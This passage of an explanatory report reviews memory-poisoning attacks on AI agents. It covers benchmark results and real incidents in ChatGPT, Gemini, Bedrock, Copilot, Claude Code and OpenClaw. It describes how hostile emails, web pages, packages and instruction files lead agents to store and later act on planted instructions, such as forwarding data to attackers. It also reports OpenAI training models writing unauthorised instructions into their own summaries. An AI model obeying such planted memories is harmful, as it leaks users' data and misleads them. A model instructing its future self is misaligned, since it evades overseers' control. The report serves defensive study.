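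A separate manager lowered the rate for every model, but for most models the drop was too small to be a defence. False preferences were usually easier to plant than actions. Pulipaka and colleagues think this is because safety training makes models more resistant to an instruction to send data somewhere than to a statement about someone's preferences.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack best. When it saved nothing, it often told the user that the document contained a hidden request, while the other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the attack. Both responses keep the memory clean, but the warning also lets the user know that the document is hostile and may affect the next agent that opens it.

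The researchers also tested the attack through to later conversations with five of the models. In these runs, the model saved the memory itself, and another model chose which memories to load. When the later conversation covered a related topic, the whole attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions. On unrelated topics, it succeeded in at most 1% of cases for preferences and 5% for actions.

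To check their simulated set-up, the researchers took attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and tried 25 on the live website of each of four assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Because the researchers had selected successful attacks, these results show that the method also works on real products but don't give a success rate for new attempts.

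### Why the results differ so much

Explicit commands entered OpenClaw's memory in 18.25% of MPBench cases, while a direct request to save something succeeded almost every time on GPT-5.5. Results vary even between tests of the same agent. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code on 360 texts, PDFs and images containing hostile instructions. The average write rate was 73.7% for OpenClaw, more than double MPBench's average, and 66.9% for Claude Code.

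The attack text accounts for much of the difference. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a weaker text, based on earlier work, with the same models and documents. On GPT-5.5, the weaker text planted false preferences in 4.2% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the stronger one. In a smaller experiment with 20 phrasings of the same request, the write rate on GPT-5.4 ranged from 0% to 100%. A low rate can therefore mean either that the agent is robust or that the test was weak. Averages also depend on the mix of attacks. MPBench includes plausible false facts, which OpenClaw seldom saved, while Huang and colleagues used only instructions.

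The software around the model matters as much. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three models in imitations of three companies' set-ups, changing the system prompt, the memory tool, the position of stored memories and the way documents appear in the prompt. With the same attack text, the write rates over 100 cases were:

| Model | GPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
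| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

The 99.8% figure thus applies only to GPT-5.5 in one set-up. The attack may have worked better in the GPT-style set-up because it shows a document as plain text with nothing around it, while the other two mark where the document begins and ends. But the researchers changed every part of the set-up at once, so their experiment can't show which part made the difference. They also used the same attack text throughout, and a text adapted to the Claude-style or Gemini-style set-up might have worked better there. They had to reconstruct the set-ups partly from leaked prompts, which may not match the real products.

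Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance comes partly from its usual set-up and partly from the model itself. In the GPT-style set-up, it saved false preferences in 98% of cases, about as often as the other models. Its rate for harmful actions rose only to 56%, while GPT-5.5 reached 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100%.

When a separate manager writes the memory, the choice of manager can matter more than the choice of assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested five small models as managers on the same conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The stricter managers often saved nothing in borderline cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also the manager in the main experiment, so the "manager saves" columns above show results for the most permissive of the five. Deployers tend to pick a cheap model as manager, and few would think of that choice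 as a security decision.

File format also affects how often an agent saves a hostile instruction. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenClaw saved the instruction from plain text in 99.4% of cases, from PDFs in 67.2% and from images in 54.5%. Claude Code's rates were 91.4%, 61.9% and 47.5%. The researchers suggest that plain text goes straight into the agent's context, whereas a PDF or image needs a tool to read it, and the software is more likely to mark a tool's output as untrusted. Both agents were tested only on two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max, so the Claude Code figures are weak evidence of how it behaves with Anthropic's own models.

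Most of these studies also keep the memory system fixed and vary the attack or the model. Yang and colleagues instead fed the same poisoned tool result to agents with five different memory systems.

Readers can't use published write rates to rank products, because changing the prompt, manager or file format can affect the rate more than changing the agent. The published rates do show that high rates are possible in ordinary configurations. To learn the rate for a particular agent, a deployer has to test it with the deployer's own prompts, memory settings and kinds of input, using several attack texts.

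### What position the attacker is in

In all the experiments so far, the attacker only plants content, by publishing a web page, sending an email or sharing a file, and then waits for an agent to read it. Huang and colleagues specify that their attacker can't send the agent a question, see its answers or learn how it is configured. This gives the attacker little control, but almost anyone can try it on any agent that reads outside material.

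Other attackers can talk to the agent, as a customer talks to a support assistant. *MIND* (2026) describes attackers who act as regular users and build up false records over several turns of conversation. In *MemPoison* (2026), the attacker plants false records through seemingly harmless conversation, from which the agent extracts facts by itself. In *InjecMEM* (2026), the attacker needs only one message and no access to the memory store. But the basic version of the attack requires full access to the underlying model, which is realistic only for models whose weights are public.

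Better separation of instructions and data doesn't stop these attackers, because the agent is right to treat them as users. The other records in memory do limit them. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested attackers who could only send queries to an agent that already held six correct records. The attack succeeded in at most 38% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and about 27% with Llama 3.1 8B, both small, old models. Yet Llama stored the malicious records in at least 94% of cases. The attack mostly failed later, when the false records had to compete with correct ones. In the sleeper study, too, memories already in the store generally made little difference to whether the model saved a new false one. A well-filled memory may therefore reduce the harm from false records without preventing the agent from storing them.

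A user who poisons a memory that nobody else loads mainly harms themselves, but the danger grows when several people share the memory. The attacker in *ShadowMerge* (2026) has an ordinary account on a platform where users share a graph memory. The attacker's message passes through the same safety checks and rate limits as everyone else's. It adds a false relationship to the graph, which then reaches another user who asks about the same subject. The same could happen in Claude's workspace-wide memory for team chat, or in an AgentCore store where two customers share an identifier by mistake.

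Some attackers can write to the store directly, without using any of the four channels. *SMSR* (2026) lists a misconfigured database, an injection attack on the database and a stolen backup as ways to get such access. Ordinary security measures, such as access controls and patching, are the main protection against this. But some people have legitimate direct access, such as anyone allowed to edit a repository's CLAUDE.md file.

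Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory, hostile users and direct access from their study, and Pulipaka and colleagues also assume that the attacker is an outsider who controls only a document. Their write rates are therefore most useful to someone running a personal agent that reads strangers' files and emails. A company whose agent keeps one memory for all its customers faces the same outsiders, but any customer could also influence what the agent tells the others.

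## How does a stored entry return to a prompt and change behaviour?

A stored entry affects the model only when software loads it into the context window. Some agents load the same memories at the start of every session, whatever the user asks. Others search the store and load only the entries that match the current request, and many products do both. The method affects how often a poisoned entry reaches the model and where in the prompt it appears.

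### Automatic loading and search

Hermes copies its two small memory files into the system prompt when a session starts. A poisoned entry in either file therefore reaches the model in every new session, even when the user asks about something unrelated. The copy in the prompt stays fixed until the session ends, so deleting an entry changes the file at once but doesn't affect a running session. Nous Research notes that a chat on Telegram or Discord can run for weeks as a single session, so a deleted entry could remain in the prompt for that long.

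Claude Code loads only the start of its auto memory index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The model opens separate topic files when it needs details. OpenClaw now loads USER.md and MEMORY.md at the start of a session and retrieves most daily notes through a search tool that matches both meaning and exact words. Dash and colleagues tested a version that relied on search alone, and they give this as one reason why poisoned entries influenced it less often than they influenced Hermes.

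When an agent retrieves memories by search, an attacker may be able to choose what kind of request brings an entry back. TinyFish describes an experiment, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, in which an agent stored a photograph of a living room. The researchers had altered the image invisibly so that later questions about furniture would retrieve it. In 78.3% of the successful attacks, the agent's written plan mentioned a brand or product category that the user had never brought up.

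### Where the text appears in the prompt

A sentence in a stranger's email first reaches the model as a tool result, which models learn to give less authority than the user's messages. If Hermes saves the sentence, it returns in the system prompt, which has the most authority. It appears there without its source, under a heading that calls the entries "your personal notes". Nous Research's *Prompt assembly* shows this block in the same system prompt as the agent's identity and the operator's instructions.

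Other products insert memory elsewhere in the prompt. Anthropic delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, so a colleague who edits that file in a shared repository can put text where the user's own words go. Software that searches memory before the model starts often places the results directly before the user's request. The text comes back as a tool result only when the model calls a search tool, and even then it comes from the agent's own memory.

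OpenClaw is a partial exception. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, the index records each entry's origin, such as the owner, the agent or an untrusted source, in a database field that the model can't write to. OpenClaw doesn't automatically load files with an untrusted origin.

Writing the source beside an entry may not reliably protect the model, and *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites conflicting results. In a study of seven models, labels stating an entry's authority cut unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few percent. In a smaller study, naming the source or adding an "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection.

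The wording of an entry also affects what the agent does, and memory systems often change that wording. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that fact extraction turns a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement. When an entry said firmly that a user had administrator clearance, agents granted access 81% of the time, whether the entry attributed the claim to a user or falsely to an official system. They granted it far less often when the wording was hedged. A summary that drops "I think" or "apparently" can therefore remove the signal that would have made the agent cautious.

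### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

MemoryDojo (Yang et al., November 2026) tracks hostile content from the tool result where it first appears to the later tasks it affects. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that share one memory. Every task runs in its own session with a fresh context window, so hostile text from an earlier session can reach the model only through memory.

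The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one domain. Another 31 mix all four domains, and a further 31 do the same after a long history of harmless conversations. The researchers added hostile text to one tool result, normally in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They wrote the text to make the agent do something easy to detect, such as send a particular email, recommend a hotel or transfer $10.

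The table shows the single-domain results for content that the researchers had not tuned. The agent and the memory systems all used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The write rate is the share of runs in which at least part of the hostile content entered memory. The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks for which the system loaded that content, and the influence rate is the share of later tasks in which the agent followed its instructions.

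| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Influence rate | Influence when retrieved | Runs with any later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 23.39% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 23.65% | 38.71% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 23.59% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 13.93% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 23.21% | 24.73% |

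The rates are related as follows:

influence rate = retrieval rate × influence when retrieved

For A-MEM, this is 89.84% × 23.39% ≈ 21.0%. Four of the systems have nearly the same value for influence when retrieved, so almost all the difference between them comes from retrieval. Judged by write rates alone, Graphiti would look as exposed as A-MEM, but the content influenced nearly three times as many later tasks with A-MEM.

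The hostile text worked more often when the agent first read it, in 21% to 25% of runs, than in any single later task. But it could work in any of a long series of later tasks, and with A-MEM it influenced at least one of them in 45.70% of runs, compared with 25.27% for the first session.

The systems' designs help explain the retrieval rates:

- **A-MEM** saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original text, and links it to related notes. A search that finds the note for an ordinary reason can bring the hostile text with it.
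- **Memora** stores short facts along with the sessions they came from, and can load both. In one run, the search returned 12 facts, and the hostile text came back in a session linked to a harmless one.
- **Letta** loads its core memory every time, so content that gets in there appears in every later session.
- **Mem0** may drop or generalise an instruction when it extracts facts, which probably explains its lower write rate.
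- **Graphiti** keeps the full session text, but its search returns only relationships between entities. In one banking run, the stored text contained the instruction word for word, while the relationships it returned left it out.

Keeping the original text preserves useful detail, along with anything a stranger inserted. The experiment can't show how much each design feature contributes, because the systems also load different amounts. A-MEM's search returned five notes, for example, and Mem0's returned 20 facts.

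When the researchers tuned the hostile content for each memory system, the influence rate rose in all five, by 1.6 percentage points for Graphiti, 9.4 for Memora, 13.1 for Mem0, 23.0 for A-MEM and 31.0 for Letta. The lower rates in the table therefore don't show how well a system would resist a determined attacker.

The effect also depends on the model, and a model that follows the instruction more often in the first session may be influenced less later. With Letta and the tuned content, GPT-5.4 mini followed the instruction in the first session in 48.39% of runs, nearly twice as often as Luna. Yet the content influenced only 4.94% of mini's later tasks, compared with 46.26% of Luna's, even though Letta retrieved it more often for mini. The researchers tuned the content on Luna, which may explain part of this gap.

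### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues call it persistence when hostile content returns in the entry that first stored it, and propagation when it returns in an entry that the system wrote or changed later. To distinguish the two, they compared the memory before and after the poisoned session and marked the entries that had received the content. If any other entry carried the content later, they counted it as propagation.

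A single session can load both kinds of entry. The table groups the sessions that retrieved hostile content by the kind of entry they loaded. It again covers untuned content on single-domain tasks.

| Memory system | Original entry only | Later entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.28% | 8.01% | 31.71% |
| Memora | 62.36% | 6.55% | 31.10% |
| Letta | 77.28% | 1.74% | 20.98% |
| Mem0 | 78.11% | 0.87% | 21.02% |
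| Graphiti | 81.86% | 5.49% | 12.66% |

Later entries were present in 18% to 40% of these sessions. Tuned content raised this to 37% to 63%. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. Propagation also makes cleanup harder, because removing the original entry leaves the later ones in place.

One precaution is to avoid saving recalled text as if it were new. OpenClaw marks text that came from memory and never extracts it as a new entry, so a fact "recalled one hundred times stays one fact". MemoryDojo also left recalled text out of each new record, but the content still spread in all five systems. The records included the agent's own messages and actions, which can repeat an instruction after the recalled text is gone.

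### What changes in a memory already in use

Most agents outside a laboratory already have stored memories when they process hostile content. To test this situation, Yang and colleagues loaded an average of 48 harmless sessions, about 500 messages, into memory before the first task. The fair comparison is with runs of the same mixed-domain tasks that started with an empty memory.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate, empty at start | Retrieval rate, with history | Influence rate, empty at start | Influence rate, with history |
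|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% |

The hostile content was still written to memory almost as often, but it was now one of many entries that could be retrieved. Even so, an attack could affect more users than the low influence rates suggest. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of the runs included at least one such task.

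Letta's influence rate fell from the highest to zero. Its retrieval rate fell to 7.94%, and the agent never followed the instruction in the sessions that loaded it. The researchers think the existing memories affected what Letta moved into its core memory and how it summarised new material. A small store that the agent always loads may therefore produce more extreme results, because content keeps returning once it is stored there but has little effect otherwise.

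Other results fit this explanation. In the mixed-domain runs without a history, Letta's influence rate stayed at about 15% even more than 30 sessions after the poisoning, while the rates for the other four systems declined. When the researchers inserted tuned content halfway through single-domain trajectories instead of at the start, Letta's rate fell from 46.26% to 6.65%. An agent of this type may be most vulnerable in its first few sessions, before ordinary memories fill the core. Mem0's rate rose from 21.02% to 25.00% in the same test, so the pattern doesn't apply to every design.

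The agent is also more likely to follow stored content that is relevant to its current task. In the mixed-domain runs, Memora retrieved the content for 71.24% of tasks outside the domain the content targeted, but the agent followed it in only 3.24% of them, compared with 24.04% within the target domain. A retrieved instruction about bank transfers may look out of place while the agent is booking a trip.

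### Storage without action

An agent can store and retrieve an instruction without carrying it out. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, studied this with 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A corrected version from October replaced the first results for these models because a bug had kept the hostile instruction from being saved properly.

Each run had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document collection and save them. One document was a false memo with an instruction to copy all outgoing emails to an outside address. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. Because the user asked the agent to save rules, the false instruction was easier to store than in most real attacks.

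Seven models sent an email to the attacker's address in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so in some runs. GPT-5.4 stored the address in all 40 runs and retrieved it in the final session every time, but never sent an email there. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, although the address was in memory in 33 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 31 of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

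These three models may not have rejected the instruction, because they sent almost no emails to anyone. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news to put in it. When Leong gave them the content and asked them to send the update, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, Haiku in 6 of 20 and Sol in 5 of 20. The follow-up can't show whether the content or the request to send made the difference, because Leong changed both at once. It does show that a stored instruction that did no harm on one task can still do harm on the next.

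What the agent had written down also mattered. In 17 of the follow-up runs of Sol and Haiku, memory held a plain instruction to forward emails, and the attacker received an email in 11 of them. In the other 23, memory held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no record of the address, and the attacker received nothing. This is a correlation, but it fits the finding in *Manufactured Confidence* that doubt in an entry's wording makes agents more cautious. Searching memory for the attacker's address would not distinguish an instruction from a warning. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, stored the address in four of ten runs, always as part of a security warning.

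Leong put a notice before the recalled text saying that it had not been validated, but GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1 each still sent the email in all 50 runs. When the system prompt explicitly banned following rules from memory, GPT-5.1 never sent the email, but GPT-4.1 mini still sent it every time.

Blocking retrieval from memory may not stop an attack if the agent can still find the original document. When Leong removed the recall tool in the final session, GPT-4.1 mini sent nothing to the attacker in 95 runs. GPT-5.1 still sent data to the attacker in 74 of 99 runs, each time after searching the document collection, where the original memo remained. With document search removed as well, neither model sent anything in 905 runs. These tests predate the bug fix, so they are better evidence that this route exists than of how often it leads to a leak.

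### The same abbreviation can mean different things

In these studies, ASR usually stands for attack success rate and RSR for retrieval success rate, but each study has its own definition of success.

| Abbreviation | Dash and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Leong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | Hostile content entered memory | The agent followed the instruction in the session where it first read it | The agent sent an email to the attacker in any session |
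| RSR | A successful write changed a later response | The system loaded the content for a later task | Not used |
| PE | Not used | A session retrieved only the original entry | "Partial Executor", a model that acts on the instruction in some runs |

RSR measures different things in MPBench and MemoryDojo. Hermes's average RSR in MPBench was 64.70%, meaning that nearly two-thirds of successful writes changed what Hermes did later. Letta's average RSR in MemoryDojo was 64.88%, which is the share of later tasks for which Letta loaded the hostile content. The agent acted on that content in only 15.30% of later tasks.

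## What has happened in real products?

Since 2024, security researchers have planted hostile memories in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic, almost always in their own accounts or test set-ups. There is much less evidence of attacks on the public. Microsoft caught companies trying to plant recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories, and criminals behind a campaign called TrapDoor planted instruction files for coding agents. In both cases, the published counts cover only attempts and don't show how many agents acted on the planted text. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, November 2026) still described memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about.

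### ChatGPT, 2024

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). By May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to abuse it. His post on the blog Embrace The Red, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, explains that text on a web page could make ChatGPT save a false memory. OpenAI closed his first report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

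In June Rehberger sent a more serious version, which combined the false memory with an older flaw. The ChatGPT app for macOS could leak text to an outside server when it displayed an image. He had reported this kind of leak in April 2023, and OpenAI had fixed it that December, but only in the web version.

In the demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT to look at a hostile website, and ChatGPT saved an instruction from the site to its memory. Every new conversation then loaded that instruction. From then on, ChatGPT also sent every user message and every reply to the attacker's server, with no sign of this on the screen.

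OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app. The fix didn't stop websites and documents from planting memories, and Rehberger told users to review their memories regularly and delete any they didn't recognise. Someone who only updated the app would have stopped the leak but kept any malicious memories already stored.

A recorded attack and a vendor's fix are strong evidence that the method worked, but they don't show that anyone else used it. Two security firms later reported similar weaknesses. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, instructions in a shared file entered ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each of the user's questions. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including ways for an attack to persist and to extract private information from users' memories. In 2026, tests by Pulipaka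 and colleagues on the live site showed that planting memories was still possible.

### Gemini, February 2025

Rehberger reported a similar result for Google's Gemini in February 2025. A hostile document contained an instruction that took effect only after the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". Gemini then saved false details about the user to long-term memory, including that he was 102 years old, and could draw on them in later conversations. MPBench later tested this kind of delayed instruction as a conditional command.

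Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, and users could delete entries in the settings, so an attentive user could have caught this attack. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low because the attacker first had to get someone to summarise a hostile document. That reasoning is weaker for an agent that opens documents by itself.

### Amazon Bedrock Agents, October 2025

In both of Rehberger's cases, the model saved the memory during the conversation. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could instead target the summary written afterwards. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, and Amazon's Nova Premier model. At the end of each session, a model summarises the user's goals and the agent's actions, and the service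 stores the summary under an identifier that normally belongs to one user.

The user gave the agent a link that the attacker had sent. The page looked like a travel guide but contained hidden text, written so that the summarising model would treat it as part of its instructions. The agent answered the user's question normally because the hidden text was unrelated to it. The attack became active only when the summary carried the hidden instruction into memory. In later sessions, the service placed the summary in the agent's system instructions, and the agent used its web tool to send the user's conversation history to the attacker.

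The web page was the only part of the summarising prompt that an outsider controlled. The attack would not have been visible in the conversation, so a deployer would have had to read the stored summary to find it. Unless the deployer deletes that summary, the instruction can remain for as long as memory is kept, up to 365 days.

Unit 42 told Amazon before publishing. Amazon welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate by turning on the prompt-attack policy in Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering feature. The researchers had left Guardrails off and used the default prompts. They agree that this is not a vulnerability in the Bedrock platform and attribute it to the general problem of prompt injection.

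The demonstration shows that untrusted content can enter memory this way in an agent with default prompts and no filter. Unit 42 didn't report a success rate or test the filter that Amazon recommends. Because the test gave each user a separate memory, a successful attack affected only the person who opened the link.

### Companies promoting themselves, February 2026

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts designed to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a seller of security products, across more than a dozen industries.

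Most major assistants accept links that pre-fill the user's message. Some companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some links also arrived by email. When someone clicks one, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page and remember the company. If the assistant complies, it saves the recommendation in its memory, where it can influence answers weeks later, when the user asks for advice on software, money or health.

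Better separation of instructions from data would not help here, just as it does not help against hostile users, because the text arrives in the user's own message. The user is deceived earlier, when they click a button without seeing everything it will send.

Microsoft documented attempts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its count doesn't show how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the entry or whether anyone bought anything because of it. The account of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Still, the wording of the links makes the companies' intent plain, and freely available website plugins and code make the technique easy to copy.

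Microsoft searched for links that carry instructions in the web address, where software can look for words such as "remember". That search would miss instructions hidden in a PDF or an email, so the 50 prompts can't show how common other forms of memory poisoning are. The lack of similar counts for documents is weak evidence that nobody plants instructions there.

Users can remove these entries if they find them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot's personalisation settings, they can view saved memories, delete them one at a time, or turn memory off. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and, in several cases, could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It also published searches that administrators can run over email, Teams messages and clicked links. A match suggests that an employee may have clicked such a link, and someone then has to check that employee's assistant.

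### MemoryTrap and Claude Code, early 2026

The attacks described so far depend on the assistant itself saving something. In MemoryTrap, an attack that Cisco tested on Claude Code and named, a program wrote directly to the agent's memory files, which are ordinary files in the user's home folder. A user asked the agent to set up a code repository, the agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. One package ran a script during installation. Install scripts are a normal feature of npm, the registry and installer for JavaScript packages, and a well-known way to deliver malware.

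The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. Claude Code then loaded the start of the relevant file into the system prompt, where the model treated it as authoritative. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a set phrase, and Claude did so every time. They then planted false security advice and asked where to store an API key, the secret that gives a program access to a service. Claude recommended putting it in a source file shared with the team and offered to create the files, without giving any warning.

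A user who restored or deleted the notes and turned auto memory off would still have left two of the script's changes in place. The script had changed Claude Code's global settings so that a command ran before every prompt and added text to the model's context. It had also edited the user's command-line start-up file to switch auto memory back on each time Claude Code opened.

After Cisco's report, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives a poisoned note less authority, though a program with the same access can still write one. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

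Anthropic has a good case for its position. Malware that can edit memory files can usually also read documents and steal passwords, and no memory system can make such a machine safe. But ordinary malware removal may miss a poisoned note. The agent can then go on writing insecure code after the user has deleted the package, and colleagues may copy that code.

Cisco's evidence is a detailed demonstration, and the vendor changed its product in response. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (April 2026), an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, describes the method as disclosed and fixed. OWASP, a nonprofit that maintains lists of software risks, also discusses the case in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, but a member of the Cisco team wrote that article, so neither account is an independent replication.

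### TrapDoor, May 2026

Criminals were using a similar route by May. According to Socket, a company that looks for malicious open-source packages, a campaign spread malware through the main package registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust (The Hacker News, 2026). It targeted developers working on AI and cryptocurrency with more than 34 packages in over 384 versions. The packages stole passwords, cloud credentials, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

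According to Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign*, several of the JavaScript packages also planted CLAUDE.md files and the equivalent rules file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Claude Code loads a project's CLAUDE.md automatically, so the agent doesn't need to save the text to memory, and a check on what the model writes to memory would miss it.

The attackers hid their instructions with zero-width characters, so someone reading one of these files in an ordinary editor could miss them. Finding the instructions takes a tool that displays or strips hidden characters.

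Uninstalling the package may not remove a file it created. Developers who installed one of the packages should look for new or changed instruction files in all their projects. They also need to replace any stolen credentials, which is more urgent than cleaning the agent's memory. If someone has committed a planted file to a shared repository, colleagues who never installed the package may load it too.

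There is strong evidence that the campaign was real. The Hacker News and Phoenix Security describe the same packages, although The Hacker News dates the earliest activity to 22 May and Phoenix Security to 19 May. The evidence that agents acted on the planted files is weaker, because the files prove only what the attackers wanted an agent to do. Most of the damage could also have come from ordinary credential theft, which does not require an agent.

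No single vendor could fix this with a patch. Loading an instruction file from the project folder is a documented and useful feature, and in Anthropic's view, the developer was responsible for checking the package.

### MemGhost and OpenClaw, July 2026

An attacker who can't get a package installed can try sending an email instead. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one email could plant a memory without the user noticing and change the agent's behaviour in a later session. In this attack, called MemGhost, the attacker didn't know which model the agent used or what was already in its memory, and never saw its replies.

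The researchers wrote 108 cases, covering false facts and false preferences, and kept 56 for testing. In each case, an agent read a mailbox with several harmless emails and one from the attacker. They ran the test in two modes. In foreground mode, a user asked the agent to check the mail. In background mode, the agent checked it on a schedule and contacted the user only if something seemed to need attention.

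GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw, and the two Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit. The complete attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the memory, its visible reply gave no sign of this, and the memory affected a later session.

| Model | Background: written | Background: complete attack | Foreground: written | Foreground: complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
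| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |

The attack usually worked better in the background, where the agent says less to the user. MiniMax-M2.5 stored almost every false memory in the foreground, but it also tended to print its reasoning in its replies, so the user could usually see what had happened. Zhang and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to notice as models learn to work without commentary.

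Simple handwritten requests to silently save something never got a memory stored on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The high success rates come from emails written by a model the researchers trained for the purpose, so they reflect what a capable attacker could achieve. The same emails worked on other agents that used GPT-5.4. In the background mode, the complete attack succeeded in 82.1% of cases on Hermes and 80.4% on NanoClaw, a smaller relative of OpenClaw. It succeeded in 85.7% when Mem0 replaced the memory files of OpenClaw or Hermes.

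The tests ran in isolated containers with invented users and a local mail server. They began with the email already in the inbox, so they didn't cover spam filters or checks on the sender's identity. Every run started from a clean workspace, which may have favoured the attacker, as an empty memory did in MemoryDojo. The study is strong evidence that a single email can be enough for the attack to succeed once an agent reads it, but it doesn't show that criminals have done this to OpenClaw's users.

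The owner can delete the false entry from OpenClaw's Markdown files, but first has to suspect that something is wrong, and then has to remove the email too. Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done made the attack much easier to notice. With this request, the complete attack succeeded in only 1.8% of foreground cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, but the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of them. The request therefore helps only users who read the report and then remove the entry.

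The researchers planned to send their findings to the developers of OpenClaw and NanoClaw and to the model companies before publication. Their paper describes this plan but includes no reply from the maintainers. OpenClaw's maintainers had already fixed a narrower problem in version 2026.2.13. Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw AI "Log Poisoning" Vulnerability Allows Malicious Content Injection* explains that outsiders could get text into the software's logs, which the agent might later read as trusted material while troubleshooting. That flaw had a definite location in the code, but MemGhost is much harder to patch because it exploits the agent's ability to read users' email and remember what matters, which users want it to do.

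Attackers can also steal what an agent remembers. The same month, Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, showed Claude's chat assistant sending his name, his employer and the answers to his security questions to an outside server, with no visible sign in the conversation. At the time, Claude summarised recent conversations every day and could search the full history. Paul considers the memory system itself secure and thinks the danger comes from combining it with an agent that can browse the web. This kind of attack doesn't require adding anything false to memory, so checking the entries for poison would not reveal it.

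### OpenAI's training runs, September 2026

Hostile content can also come from the model itself. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during training some models had written unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* that OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and that at least one changed what the model did next.

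These summaries carried a task forward within training, and nothing indicates that any customer's agent was involved. The number is also small and comes from a single run. But screening every email, web page and file would not catch an instruction that the model itself put into a summary. To catch it, a deployer would also have to check what the agent writes, regardless of what it has read.

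## Which defences keep hostile content out, and at what cost?

To defend against hostile text, a deployer can filter what the agent reads, restrict what it saves, check each entry before storing it, record where the entry came from, limit which actions the agent can later base on it, and monitor the store. Filters are the easiest to add because they don't change the memory system, but they give the least protection against false statements.

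### Filters on incoming text

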